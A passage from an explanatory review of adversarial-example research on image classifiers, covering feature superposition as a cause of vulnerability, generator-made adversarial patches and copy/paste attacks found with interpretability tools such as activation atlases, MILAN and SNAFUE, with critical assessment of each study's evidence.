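| Network with 2 latents | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Network with 5 latents | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The 92.0% seems inconsistent with finding no adversarial examples, unless the remaining errors are cases where the network was already wrong or the attack changed the right answer. The number of classes alone can't explain the decline, since ten classes in five latents gave 87.2% and six classes in two latents gave 31.0%. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that widening the layer until m equals k also adds capacity. Widening the layer doesn't remove the overlap from a trained network of fixed width.

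A further test addresses the confounding objection more directly. During training, the researchers kept one class's direction at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the other classes then left that class's inputs unchanged. An attacker could still use the class, but it no longer overlapped with the others.

Another objection is that the measure of features per dimension, the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of latents, depends on the scale of the weights. In a ReLU classifier without thresholds, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 would raise this measure 100-fold without changing any answers. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, note the same problem and use a different measure for real networks. The objection is much weaker for the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, which uses the same weights to compress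 the input and rebuild it. Larger weights would make the output too large, so each stored feature gets a direction with a length of about 1, and the sum of squares roughly counts the stored features.

### Predicting which inputs an attack will change

In a linear network the best attack has an exact formula. Let Wₑ be the table of weights that turns the input into latents, and let wₛ and wₜ be the directions from which the network reads the source and target classes. Stevinson and colleagues prove that, for a perturbation of limited length, the one that most raises the target's score relative to the source's is proportional to

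Wₑᵀ(wₜ − wₛ)

The latents have to move in the direction wₜ − wₛ, and Wₑᵀ translates that movement into changes to the input. In the trained toy networks, an input for class c moves the latents roughly along w꜀, the direction from which the network reads that class. The attack therefore changes the input for class c in proportion to w꜀ · (wₜ − wₛ).

For example, suppose three classes share two dimensions, with class 1 pointing east and class 2 pointing north. An attack from class 1 to class 2 then has to move the latents northwest. If class 3 points northeast, it is at right angles to that movement, so the attack does not change its input. If class 3 points southeast, the changes to the inputs for classes 1, 2 and 3 are in the proportions −1, +1 and −1.41. The largest change is to the input for class 3, which is neither the source nor the target.

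The group compared the formula with attacks found by projected gradient descent. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 with six classes in two latents and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 latents. For random directions it was 0.00. Gradients in a linear network always have the form the formula gives, so a gradient-based attack should match it whether or not the directions overlap. The match is therefore weak evidence for superposition, and the evidence that overlap matters comes from the experiments that changed the overlap.

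### Why attacks would transfer between networks

Rotating all of a network's feature directions together doesn't change the dot products between them, so it doesn't change the best attack either. Two networks with different weights can therefore be vulnerable to the same perturbation if their features are arranged the same way except for a rotation. Stevinson and colleagues propose that separately trained networks settle on the same arrangement because of correlations in the data. Features that often occur together interfere often, so arranging them to limit the damage reduces the training loss more.

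In one experiment, networks were trained from different random starting weights on three kinds of data, and attacks made for one network were tested on another. When the inputs were independent, the arrangement of feature directions differed between networks, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs for certain pairs of classes tended to occur together, the directions for each pair were at right angles but the rest of the arrangement could vary, and 33% transferred. In the third dataset, the classes formed a ring in which neighbors often occurred together. This fixed nearly the whole arrangement, and 98% transferred.

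This is an intervention on the data, and it has a large effect. It gives a concrete reason why networks might share a defect, which the bug view had assumed without explaining. But the transfer results come only from the toy task, and one of the group's image experiments suggests a limit. Small image classifiers trained from scratch arranged their classes in similar ways, for example with cats near dogs. A classifier pretrained on millions of other images, which was nearly perfect on CIFAR-10, spaced the ten classes about equally and put them in a different order each time. If attacks on such networks transfer, shared geometry in the last layer is probably not the reason.

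### Evidence from image classifiers

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real classifier, so researchers have to measure superposition indirectly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of learned features, only a few of which can be active at once. This reconstruction should be harder when the layer stores more features and they overlap more.

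Gorton and Lewis compared ResNet-18 ImageNet classifiers that had received different amounts of adversarial training. Autoencoders with the same number of active features reconstructed the latents of more robust classifiers more accurately. They manipulated robustness directly through the training, but only inferred superposition from the reconstruction error. They say they have no hypothesis for the lower error other than reduced superposition. But the latents of robust networks may vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlap.

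They also counted active features during attacks. In the last stage of the network, projected gradient descent raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, as one would expect if an attack works by activating many interfering features. The fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128. The comparison didn't include random noise, so some of the increase may be a general response of autoencoders to unusual inputs.

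Stevinson and colleagues changed how much class directions overlap in real classifiers, though only in the last layer. They inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores of a vision transformer. For each successful attack, they measured the correlation between how far the perturbation moved each class's score and how far the overlaps predicted it would move. They left out the source and target classes, which would match anyway. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the average correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. An attack that made the model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps predicted. Two other network designs showed the same trend.

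Part of this is unavoidable because if a network computes ten scores from two numbers, almost any change that moves its answer from truck to car must also move the other eight scores. The effect also appeared without a narrow layer when the researchers increased weight decay, a training penalty on large weights that reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used. The correlation rose from 0.14 at a weight decay of 0.1, the setting in their main experiments, to 0.79 at 1.5.

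A check in the paper's appendix seems more important for deciding whether superposition causes the vulnerability. Widening the narrow layer from two latents to ten cut the average overlap between class directions from about 0.61 to 0.12. Accuracy on clean images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under attack only rose from 11.5% to 13.8%. Of the images each network classified correctly before the attack, the widest network still classified 15% correctly under attack, compared with 20% for the narrowest. Accuracy on blurred and noisy images improved with width, so the researchers conclude that the vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity. The result also means that overlap in the last layer isn't the main reason these classifiers fail, although it affects which scores an attack moves. Overlap in earlier layers, which this experiment neither changed nor measured, could still be the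 main reason. The researchers claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not necessary.

### Robust networks that store more features

If superposition were the main cause, adversarial training should reduce it everywhere. Bereska and colleagues tested this prediction with another measure based on sparse autoencoders. They compute each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation and define the number of effective features as

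F = exp(−sum of pᵢ log pᵢ)

If 50 features are equally active, F is 50. Features that are rarely active add little to F. Superposition is F divided by the number of latents.

On small image datasets with ten classes, adversarial training reduced the number of effective features by up to 60%. On two-class versions of the same datasets, it as much as doubled the number. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. Wider networks gained more. The researchers suggest that networks become robust by adding features if they have spare capacity, but have to drop some if they don't.

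This doesn't necessarily contradict the ResNet-18 results of Gorton and Lewis, because ImageNet has 100 times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and leaves a network of the same size with less spare capacity. The two studies also measure different things, and neither measures the angles between features directly. A network could store more features and still arrange them so that an attacker gains less from the overlap. But the claim that robustness requires less superposition looks false.

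In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tested which features a toy network drops, using 30 strong features to stand in for robust ones and 70 weak features for non-robust ones. At all four sparsity levels, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features, while ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels. On this account, adversarial training removes non-robust features, leaving fewer to fit into the same space. But the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, so the same relative error in a strong feature added 900 times as much to the loss. This difference alone would make the network drop weak features first. The network was also trained to reconstruct its input, so there were no class labels for the weak features to predict.

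Comparisons between network shapes have also been used against the superposition account. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained more than 1,200 networks and found that deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones that used the same amount of computation. Under the superposition account, narrow layers should be easier to attack if each layer has to carry the same information about an image, because they must pack it more densely.

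One reply is that a deep network needn't hold the same features in every layer, so it may have no more superposition than a shallow one with as many neurons. Huang and colleagues also trained all of their networks adversarially. Their result may show which network shapes learn best from adversarial training, and it is weak evidence about why normally trained networks are vulnerable. The objection would be much stronger if someone had measured how much features overlap in these networks.

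### Reading an attack when features overlap

The three-class example shows how an analyst could misread an attack. The perturbation that turns class 1 into class 2 mostly lowers the evidence for class 3, so an analyst might conclude that the network has learned to treat the absence of class 3 as a sign of class 2. That rule correctly predicts what the network will do, but it is a side effect of fitting three classes into two dimensions, and nothing in the training data made it useful.

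A non-robust feature differs from interference between features because it helps to classify ordinary photographs. The two can occur together, and Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction interferes with the directions that decide the class. This makes it harder to tell from a perturbation alone what a network learned to detect. Transfer to other networks doesn't settle the matter either. Crawford and colleagues use a score to identify bugs, on the assumption that a perturbation reflects something in the data if it changes other networks' outputs. But if the data also determine how features overlap, a perturbation that exploits the overlap could change those outputs too.

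Superposition explains the relabeling result less easily. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new network can learn from perturbations because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful circuits, but they say this only in one line of a table and don't test it. For the new network to recognize real deer, the features in the perturbations would have to appear in photographs of deer, or overlap with "deer" in the new network much as they did in the old one.

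A 2025 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, proposes separating a network's "real weights" from its "interference weights" so that researchers can consider interference only when it is relevant. The article argues that the real weights probably matter most for alignment, though its authors aren't fully convinced. Someone looking for failures has to consider the interference too, because it can cause errors on ordinary inputs. In the pentagon, the two neighbors of feature 1 occur together in one ordinary input in 400, and the network then detects a feature that isn't there. An attack can show which combination to test for if a person can recognize the features in the perturbation.

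## Adversarial patches made with an image generator

People are more likely to recognize the features in a perturbation if an image generator made it. In *One Thing to Fool them All*, Casper, Nadeau and Kreiman (2022) used a generator to make adversarial patches that look like objects or textures instead of noise. They examined the patches for hints about what a network responds to, then tested those hints with copy/paste attacks. The final version of the paper, which adds Dylan Hadfield-Menell as an author, is titled *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*.

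### Why a generator's patches don't look like noise

The generator comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish generated images from photographs. As both improve, the generator's latents come to control the ways photographs differ, such as in shape, color and texture. Casper and colleagues used BigGAN, an existing generator for the ImageNet classes. They kept its weights fixed and perturbed the latents in its inner layers.

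The attack still follows a gradient, but the gradient now passes through the generator. Let J be the table of derivatives that states how much each pixel changes when each latent changes. Then

gradient for the latents = Jᵀ × gradient for the pixels

The multiplication removes any part of the pixel gradient that small changes to the latents can't produce.

Suppose a generator has one latent and always gives two neighboring pixels the same brightness. Brightening the left pixel by one unit raises the target class's score by 1, while brightening the right pixel by one unit lowers it by 0.8. An attack on the pixels brightens the left one and darkens the right one by one unit each, which raises the score by 1.8 and leaves a light-and-dark pattern. An attack on the latent has to change both pixels together, and brightening both raises the score by only 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Over thousands of pixels,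 the alternating changes that make ordinary perturbations look like noise mostly cancel, and broader changes in color or shape remain.

In this example, the attack on the latent has to change the pixels nine times as much for the same effect, so the result is easier to see. That suits an analyst, who doesn't need the change to be subtle. But the attack no longer finds the change the network is most sensitive to, and it can't find features that the generator can't draw. Pushing the inner latents to unusual values can also produce patterns that no photograph has. Casper and colleagues found that their patches often had the slightly unnatural forms typical of generated images.

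### Patches, regions and generalized patches

The group mainly attacked a ResNet50, a widely used ImageNet classifier with 50 layers. In their patch attack, the generator produces a square image, which the program pastes into a photograph. The patch covers one-sixteenth of the photograph, or 56 by 56 pixels if the photograph is 224 by 224.

The region attack changes part of a generated image. Inside the generator, the latents of a layer form a grid, with a list of numbers at each position. The attack replaces a square of this grid with latents found by optimization. The generator's remaining layers then finish the image and blend the new feature into its surroundings, so the visible change isn't square. In one example from Casper and colleagues, a region attack on a generated limousine made the network classify the image as a bow tie with 90.4% confidence. However, region attacks work only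 on generated images.

A generalized patch gets around this because the program cuts the new feature out of the altered image. The program measures how much each pixel differs between the original and the altered image, smooths the differences, and keeps the 10% of pixels with the largest smoothed differences. The resulting patch can have any shape, and anyone can paste it into a photograph.

The researchers also tried channel attacks, which changed a quarter of the numbers at every position in the grid and altered textures across the whole image. They had trouble making these attacks universal, so they used class-universal ones instead. Patch attacks were generally the most successful.

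### Averaging over images, transformations and locations

All of the attacks search for a latent perturbation δ that solves

minimize the average of [ −log P(t | A(δ, x, l, r)) + R ] over images x, locations l and transformations r

This is the patch objective of Brown and colleagues, except that A builds the altered image from the perturbed latents and R adds penalties on the image's appearance. Region attacks don't vary the location, because the feature stays where the generator placed it.

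The logarithm in the loss favors patches that have some effect on every image. Suppose one patch produces 99.9% confidence in the target class on half of the images and 0.1% on the other half. Its average loss is about 3.45. A patch that produces 10% confidence on every image has a lower loss, 2.30, even though its average confidence is a fifth as high.

Requiring a perturbation to work on many images also seems to make it easier for people to interpret. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* reports a test on a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes. When the researchers cut universal perturbations into sections, the sections that best fooled the network also looked most like the target class to a person. Universal perturbations kept some of their effect when the researchers moved them across the image, while the effect of perturbations made for a single image fell to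 chance after a shift of more than eight pixels.

Universal patches are readable, but they show only part of what the network uses. The same researchers repeated the relabeling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, in which a new network learns from perturbations alone. The new network reached 74.5% accuracy with per-image perturbations and 23.2% with universal ones, compared with about 10% for guessing. Requiring a perturbation to work across images apparently excludes many useful non-robust features as well as accidental details.

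The transformations add to this effect. Casper and colleagues randomly varied the patches' color, blur, noise, rotation and perspective. Blurring destroys patterns that depend on exact pixel values, so the optimization is unlikely to produce them.

### Penalties that disguise a patch

The researchers wanted some of their patches to look like one object to a person and another to the network. They couldn't ask a person to judge the patch at each of thousands of optimization steps, so the penalties in R stand in for that judgment:

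- **Total variation** adds up the differences between neighboring pixels. In a row of eight pixels, alternating black and white gives a total of 7, while four black pixels followed by four white ones give 1. The penalty discourages fine patterns.
- **Realism** is the discriminator's loss on the patch. It grows as the discriminator becomes more certain that the patch is not a photograph.
- **Resemblance to some class** is the entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ of a second classifier's confidences pᵢ in the patch. It is about 6.9 when 1,000 classes are equally likely and 0 when one class has all the confidence, so the penalty pushes the patch toward looking like a definite object.
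- **Non-resemblance to the target class** adds the logarithm of the second classifier's confidence in the target. A confidence of 90% adds −0.1 and a confidence of 1% adds −4.6, so the loss falls as the patch looks less like the target.

Region and generalized patch attacks also penalize the altered image for looking different from the original. The optimization, rather than a person, determines which class of object serves as the disguise, based on what lowers the loss.

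The group used adversarially trained networks for the second classifier because the resulting patches were easier to interpret. A likely reason is that a faint perturbation can change an ordinary network's output, so the optimization could satisfy the penalties without making the patch look like anything to a person.

### Disguised patches on screen and on paper

Casper and colleagues made 250 universal patches with random target classes and compared them with 250 from each of several reduced versions of the method. One version optimized pixels instead of latents, and others each left out one disguise penalty. The simplest optimized pixels without any disguise penalties, as in the patch attack of Brown and colleagues. Every patch, including the pixel patches, started as a generated image and so began with some disguise.

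The group measured how recognizable a patch was by the confidence of another network, Inception-v3, which was not used in the optimization. On average, the full method did at least as well as the alternatives both at fooling the ResNet50 and at making patches that looked like a definite object. The exception was the version without the realism penalty, which appeared to do better on one measure and worse on the other. Inception-v3 is a weak substitute for a person, though, because networks can be confident about images that people would describe differently, which is why adversarial examples exist.

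Individual patches could be very effective. When the researchers inserted one at random into other images, the classifier's average confidence in "ring snake" was 75.5%, although its confidence in "beer bottle" was 90% when the patch was shown by itself. Other disguises were much less successful, and for four of the five generalized patches displayed, the classifier had 15.5% confidence or less in the class the patch was supposed to resemble.

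As a baseline, the researchers used natural images of the target class as patches. Mean confidence in the target class was only 0.0024, close to the 0.001 that each class would get if all 1,000 were equally likely. A small picture of the target object was a far weaker attack than a synthesized patch, as in Brown and colleagues' control with a real toaster.

The group then tested whether the patches worked when printed. They made 100 more, printed the ten that produced the highest average confidence in the target class, and photographed them beside nine household items, such as a banana and a backpack. The network had classified all nine items correctly without a patch. In one case, it classified a photograph of jeans as "jean" with 97.7% confidence. With a patch that looked like an owl beside the jeans, it chose "loggerhead", a kind of turtle, with 93.0% confidence.

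Across all 90 photographs, the mean target confidence was 0.312 (standard deviation 0.318). The ordinary pixel patches did better, at 0.474 (standard deviation 0.423), so the generator gave no advantage for attacking a network in the physical world. The researchers didn't test the difference for significance because the same ten patches appear beside every object. The result is still useful for interpretation. Printing and photographing a patch changes its lighting, angle and resolution, and at least some of the patches contained features robust enough to survive this, although the ten patches used were the best of 100.

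The researchers also made patches against a collection of other networks and tested them on the ResNet50. Many failed, but a sizable fraction produced a mean target confidence above 0.1. Some of the features therefore affect more than one network.

### From colored balls to a traffic light

When Casper and colleagues used patches for interpretation, they dropped the disguise penalties, because a disguise hides the connection between a patch and its target class that an analyst wants to see. Patches for the class "barbershop" showed the stripes of a barber's pole, and patches for "bikini" showed a particular type of skin. The first is a sensible association for the network to have learned, but the second is not. The group notes that an ordinary visualization of either class could have revealed the same associations.

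The bee example also led to a prediction about photographs. The researchers optimized patches to make the network label many different bee images "fly," and the patches showed colored balls. They then looked for a real object with this appearance and guessed that a traffic light might have the same effect. They pasted a photograph of one into a photograph of a bee that the network had labeled "bee" with 55% confidence. The network labeled the combined image "fly" with 97% confidence.

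This tests the interpretation because nobody optimized the traffic light against the network. A synthesized patch may show colored balls and also contain a faint pattern that causes the misclassification by itself. In that case, "colored balls" would describe the patch correctly but not explain why the network fails, and a photograph that shares only the colored balls should have no effect. The description could have failed this test, whereas most captions that researchers attach to pictures of a network's features face no such test.

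Other researchers had already made copy/paste attacks using different interpretability tools. Natural mimicry provides a similar test without pasting. The mimic octopus imitates the banding of a sea snake but not its shape, and the ResNet50 labeled a photograph of the octopus "sea snake" with 57.3% confidence.

### Features that separate two similar classes

An analyst could also start from a visualization of the target class, an image optimized to produce the highest possible score for "fly". But bees and flies share many features, so the image might be full of wings, which would do little to explain why the network would call a particular insect a fly and not a bee.

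Under softmax, the odds of "fly" against "bee" depend only on the difference between the two scores. Suppose that adding wings raises both scores by 3, while adding colored balls raises the fly score by 1 and lowers the bee score by 1. A visualization that maximizes the fly score would show wings, because they raise it more. But in a picture of a bee, adding wings leaves the odds unchanged, while adding colored balls multiplies them by e², or about 7.4. A patch optimized on bee images would therefore show colored balls.

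To see whether this happens in practice, Casper and colleagues visualized the same classes, with six images for each. They found limited evidence of anything like traffic lights in the fly images. In another copy/paste attack, they had used a blue object to make the network classify an Indian elephant as an African one, but the visualizations of African elephants were no bluer than those of Indian elephants.

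The comparison supports their account only weakly. An earlier version of the paper calls a resemblance between the fly images and traffic lights plausible, so the visualizations may have contained the same hint. The researchers also knew what they were looking for. A fairer comparison would be to show each set of images to people who hadn't seen the other set and count how many successful objects they suggested.

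### How far the photographs support the interpretation

The published examples are a selection. For each pair of classes, the researchers pasted the object into 50 photographs from ImageNet's validation set and displayed the six with the highest confidence in the target class. The earlier version gives the average target confidence for these six images:

| Source and target class | Pasted object | Before | After |
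|---|---|---|---|
| Bee to fly | Traffic light | 29.8% | 86.6% |
| Indian elephant to African elephant | Blue object | 43.7% | 72.6% |
| Pufferfish to lionfish | Butterfly wings | 2.0% | 46.5% |

Before the researchers pasted anything, the network already had 29.8% confidence in "fly" for these six bees and was nearly undecided about the elephants. Choosing images by their final confidence favors those that started near the target class. The pufferfish ended with the lowest confidence, but they started near zero, so this bias explains less of their result. The averages show that the pasted objects strongly affected some photographs, but not how much they affected a typical one.

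A person also had to think of the traffic light, and the researchers allowed themselves to try up to ten natural patches to find one that worked. If each irrelevant object had a 10% chance of causing enough errors to look like a success, at least one of ten would do so 65% of the time. A traffic light that worked on the first try would therefore be much stronger evidence than one that worked on the tenth.

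Covering part of the bee could also have an effect. The group had its clearest successes with related classes, where hiding a feature such as the bee's stripes might be enough to make "fly" the more likely answer. Pasting unrelated objects of the same size in the same place would measure this effect. A successful paste confirms that the photograph contains something the network associates with flies, but that could be the traffic light's colored lamps, its dark casing or its long shape. Pasting plain colored balls, or a traffic light in shades of gray, would help to show which of these matters.

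Even though the photograph of the traffic light succeeded, the synthesized patch may still owe much of its effect to motifs that nobody noticed. Testing both on the same 50 images would help estimate how much the description leaves out. If the synthesized patch fooled the network on 45 images and the traffic light on only six, "colored balls" would be a poor summary of the patch.

The disguised patches have a related problem. One patch for "pufferfish" clearly depicts a crane, and the network labels it as a crane at full size. But the patch also has some of a pufferfish's coloring and patterning. Casper and colleagues suggest that the crane's details may become less prominent when the patch shrinks, leaving the pufferfish texture to determine the answer. To that extent, the patch isn't disguised and the network's answer isn't entirely wrong. They add that the pufferfish is much easier to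 see once you know it is the target. Knowing the target also makes it easier to see a fly in a traffic light.

Despite these weaknesses, the bee result is good evidence that the method can suggest real failures. Confidence in "fly" rose to 97% for a photograph of a traffic light, which is a large effect, and the idea of using a bee came from the patches. The result is weaker evidence about how often a person's first reading of a patch is right, because measuring that would require a record of all the guesses, including the wrong ones.

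### Training on the attacks

If the patches reveal weaknesses, training on them might repair the network. Casper and colleagues tried this on five pairs of similar classes, such as lions and tigers. For each pair and type of attack, they built a set of 1,024 images, half from each class. Half of the images contained an adversarial feature, and these were split between the classes so that the presence of a patch didn't indicate the class. They then trained the network further to tell the two classes apart.

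Accuracy rose by 42 percentage points on average, with gains of 60 points for patches, 33 for channel attacks and 32 for region attacks. The largest gain was 69 points, for patches on scuba divers and snorkels, so accuracy there must have started at 31% or lower, which is worse than guessing between two classes.

So the network can learn to disregard these features when it sees enough examples. But telling two classes apart is much easier than choosing among 1,000, and a new attack on the retrained network might find other features. These attacks also take longer to generate than ordinary perturbations, so using them throughout training would be slow.

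### Changing one visible property at a time

In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast about AI safety research, Casper said that the patches of about 2017 were very hard to interpret and that GANs made them more coherent. He said that diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps, then produced features that looked better and fitted more convincingly into an image. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) reports that an entry based on a modified version of GAN patches still set a new record on a benchmark for finding trojans.

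Other methods make smaller, more specific perturbations. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes an earlier method, StylEx, that perturbs the latents of a StyleGAN generator one at a time. In this type of generator, a single latent often controls one visible property. If the network's answer changes when only the eyebrows do, the analyst has fewer possible explanations to consider than with a patch full of different shapes.

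*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) automates much of this process with a program called Detect. Detect uses gradients to find the latents that most affect a classifier's score and changes each by a fixed amount. When a change lowers the score by more than 40%, a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, compares the images before and after and decides whether the change concerns the property the classifier is supposed to detect. The program repeats the comparison on several images and takes a majority vote.

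One of the classifiers they tested detected eyeglasses with 99.70% accuracy on ordinary test images. In this task, changes to eyebrows, facial expression or sunlight could lower a classifier's confidence, and sometimes changed its answer. The researchers found that a convolutional network with all its weights trained for the task tended to rely on such local cues, while a vision transformer whose main layers they kept fixed relied more on global properties, such as the surroundings.

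Detect leaves less room for interpretation than Casper and colleagues had with their patches, because the program applies the same rule to every latent. But StyleGAN doesn't separate visible properties perfectly. If a latent adds glasses and also slightly alters the eyebrows, the researchers count the whole change as relevant, so a classifier responding to the eyebrows would appear to be working correctly. The test images are also still generated, so what looks like a change in the eyebrows could include a pattern that no camera would record. Testing the eyebrows with natural photographs would rule this out, as the traffic light did for the colored balls, but a person or program would have to choose the photographs.

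## Photographs that fool a classifier when pasted into other photographs

People found other copy/paste attacks using tools that show what a network's inner layers compute. They studied a tool's output and guessed which object would cause an error. In 2022 a program called SNAFUE automated this step by searching a large collection of photographs, which made it possible to count how often such attacks work.

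### A baseball in a photograph of a whale

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) maps the features of InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier. The researchers ran one million training images through it and recorded a layer's latents, a list of numbers, at one random position in each image. They used a standard algorithm to arrange the million lists on a plane so that similar ones lay close together. They then divided the plane into a grid, averaged the latents in each cell, and optimized an image to reproduce each average. On the resulting map, called an activation atlas, features such as animal heads, fur, water, text and fruit each occupy their own region.

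Each cell is also labeled with the class whose score its latents raise most. To estimate this effect, the researchers multiplied each latent by the gradient of the class score with respect to that latent and summed the products. For two similar classes, they subtracted one class's estimate from the other's and arranged the cells by the difference. Features that favor "grey whale" then appear at one end and those that favor "great white shark" at the other.

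One of the shark features contributed most strongly to a third class, "baseball". It seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. The researchers therefore pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, the answer was "baseball".

The same method revealed two more objects. A round, shiny, metallic feature made the network favor "scuba diver" over "snorkel", but it supported "steam locomotive" most strongly, apparently because the network used it for both locomotives and air tanks. Noodles made the network favor "wok" over "frying pan", although pasting them in had a weaker effect.

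The group then tested ten patches for each pair of classes on 1,000 training photographs of the source class. The network switched to the target class on about two in five photographs, or one in two when the researchers used the best corner and size for the patch. They also pasted in random noise to check that their patches did more than hide the original object, a control that the bee example lacked. Carter and colleagues say that synthesized adversarial patches work much more reliably than theirs, and that they found no such attack for some pairs of classes.

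### Choosing an object from descriptions of neurons

Reading an atlas takes judgment, because somebody has to recognize what each synthesized picture shows. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, wrote a program that describes single neurons in words. (A neuron here is one latent, which this type of network computes at every position in the image.) They studied a ResNet-18 trained to recognize scenes, using photographs in which people had labeled the pixels with concepts such as "water" or "blue". For each neuron, the program searched for a logical combination of concepts that applied where the neuron was most active. It scored each combination by

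overlap = (positions where the neuron is active and the description applies) / (positions where at least one of these is true)

The best single-concept description of one neuron was "bullring", with an overlap of 0.05. Allowing up to ten concepts produced a list of sports fields that excluded football fields and raised the overlap to 0.17. Even with ten concepts, the average overlap for the whole layer was only 0.099, so the descriptions fit loosely. Copy/paste attacks tested whether the descriptions predicted anything.

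Mu and Andreas used the weights between neurons and classes to find the neurons that contributed most to a scene. From those neurons' descriptions, they then chose objects that didn't belong in the scene. For example, a neuron that raised the score for "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the network's prediction changed to "clean room". A cradle pasted into a street scene produced "fire escape", presumably because both have vertical rails. The igloo worked quite reliably unless it was too small, but the cradle worked less reliably.

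Some of the attacks also worked on three other scene classifiers. Turning the water blue in a photograph of a swimming hole changed several networks' answer to "grotto", but the igloo attack worked only on the original network. Mu and Andreas infer that the grotto error reflects a bias in the training data and the igloo error a quirk of one network. Comparing networks is a sensible first test, though the data might also lead many networks to arrange their features with the same harmful overlaps.

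Their program can use only concepts that somebody labeled in advance. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, removed this restriction with MILAN, a program that captions neurons in ordinary language. They collected 60,000 human descriptions of the image regions that most activated about 20,000 neurons, and trained a captioning model on them. For a neuron with regions E, MILAN looks for the description d with the highest value of

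log P(d | E) − 0.2 × log P(d)

The first term measures how likely a person is to describe these regions as d. The second favors descriptions that people rarely give for other neurons. Suppose the probability that a person would say "animals" is 10% for these regions and 5% for neurons in general, and the probabilities for "dog noses" are 8% and 0.1%. "Animals" then scores −1.70 and "dog noses" scores −1.14, so MILAN chooses "dog noses".

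For their attacks, the group looked for neurons whose captions combined dissimilar things. One neuron's caption mentioned animals and vehicles, and the neuron strongly influenced the scores for "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". When the group pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, the network labeled the image "amphibian". In ImageNet, "amphibian" is a class of amphibious vehicles, so the network had more or less recognized the pasted object, although the group presents the result as a vehicle mistaken for an animal.

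The approach could still find real failures, as long as the caption mentions both things the neuron responds to. MILAN sometimes leaves one out. For example, one neuron responded to dog faces and cupcakes, but its caption didn't mention the cupcakes.

### Automating the search

All of these attacks required a person to study the network and think of an object. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, introduced SNAFUE (search for natural adversarial features using embeddings) to do this without a person. The user supplies a source class and a target class. The program makes synthetic patches for that pair and then looks for photographs that produce similar latents in the network. The steps are:

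1. Make 30 adversarial patches with an image generator, optimized to work at any location in any image of the source class, and keep the best ten.
2. Run each of the ten through the target network by itself and record its embedding in the layer just before the class scores. Do the same for 265,457 natural images.
3. Weight the embeddings of the synthetic patches, so that the more informative latents and the more successful patches count for more.
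4. Rank the natural images by their highest cosine similarity to any synthetic patch. Skip every image for which the target class is among the network's ten most likely answers, and take the top 300.
5. Paste each of the 300 at random locations into the 50 validation photographs of the source class. Keep the ten that raise the network's confidence in the target class most.

The natural images came from ImageNet, a smaller version of it, and two collections with many surfaces and textures. The sources listed in the paper add up to 245,457 images, so one of the figures is wrong. The natural images' embeddings are the same for every attack, so the program computes them only once. Pasting every image into all 50 source photographs would take more than 13 million runs of the network for each attack, while step 5 takes 15,000. Most of the remaining computation goes into making the synthetic patches.

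Step 3 weights each latent by how consistently the ten synthetic patches activate it. The program divides the latent's standard deviation over the patches by its mean, and the weight is 1 minus this ratio, or 0 if the ratio is greater than 1. A latent with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.75, while one with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.6 gets 0. A latent that all ten patches activate to a similar degree may well be part of the reason they work. It could also reflect something that all images from this generator have in common, and comparing the patches with ordinary generated images would help rule that out.

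The program also weights each synthetic patch by how much it raises the average confidence in the target class. It rescales these increases so that the best patch gets a weight of 1 and the worst gets 0. Increases of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would become weights of 1, 0.5 and 0. As written, the method multiplies each patch's embedding by its weight. This should hardly affect the ranking, because multiplying an embedding by a positive constant doesn't change its cosine similarities. Only the worst patch would drop out, since its embedding becomes zero. The weights would matter more if the program applied them to the similarities instead.

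### Attacks between similar classes

The researchers first tried to reproduce all nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that they knew of. Three came from Carter and colleagues, three from Hernandez and colleagues, and three from the earlier work with generator patches. For each attack, SNAFUE found photographs that worked. Most showed features similar to those people had chosen, and some showed new ones. SNAFUE attacked a ResNet-18, while most of the original attacks were on other networks, so these weaknesses don't seem to be limited to one design. The test was favorable, though, because other researchers had already shown that these pairs of classes were vulnerable.

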